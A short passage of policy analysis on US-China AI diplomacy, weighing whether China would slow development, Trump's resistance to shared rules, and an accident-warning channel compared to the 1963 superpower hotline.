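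Xi's support for cooperation does not show that China would stop. A follower gains whenever the leader slows down, and Chinese companies have kept releasing stronger models. Trump's resistance does not fit Anthropic's hopes, since the leading country has been less willing to discuss common rules. A lead of 12 to 24 months might change his mind, but he could also take it as proof that America needs no agreement.

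The governments have made the most progress on warning each other about accidents, which does not require either to stop developing AI. The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline, which the superpowers set up nine years before they limited their missiles.
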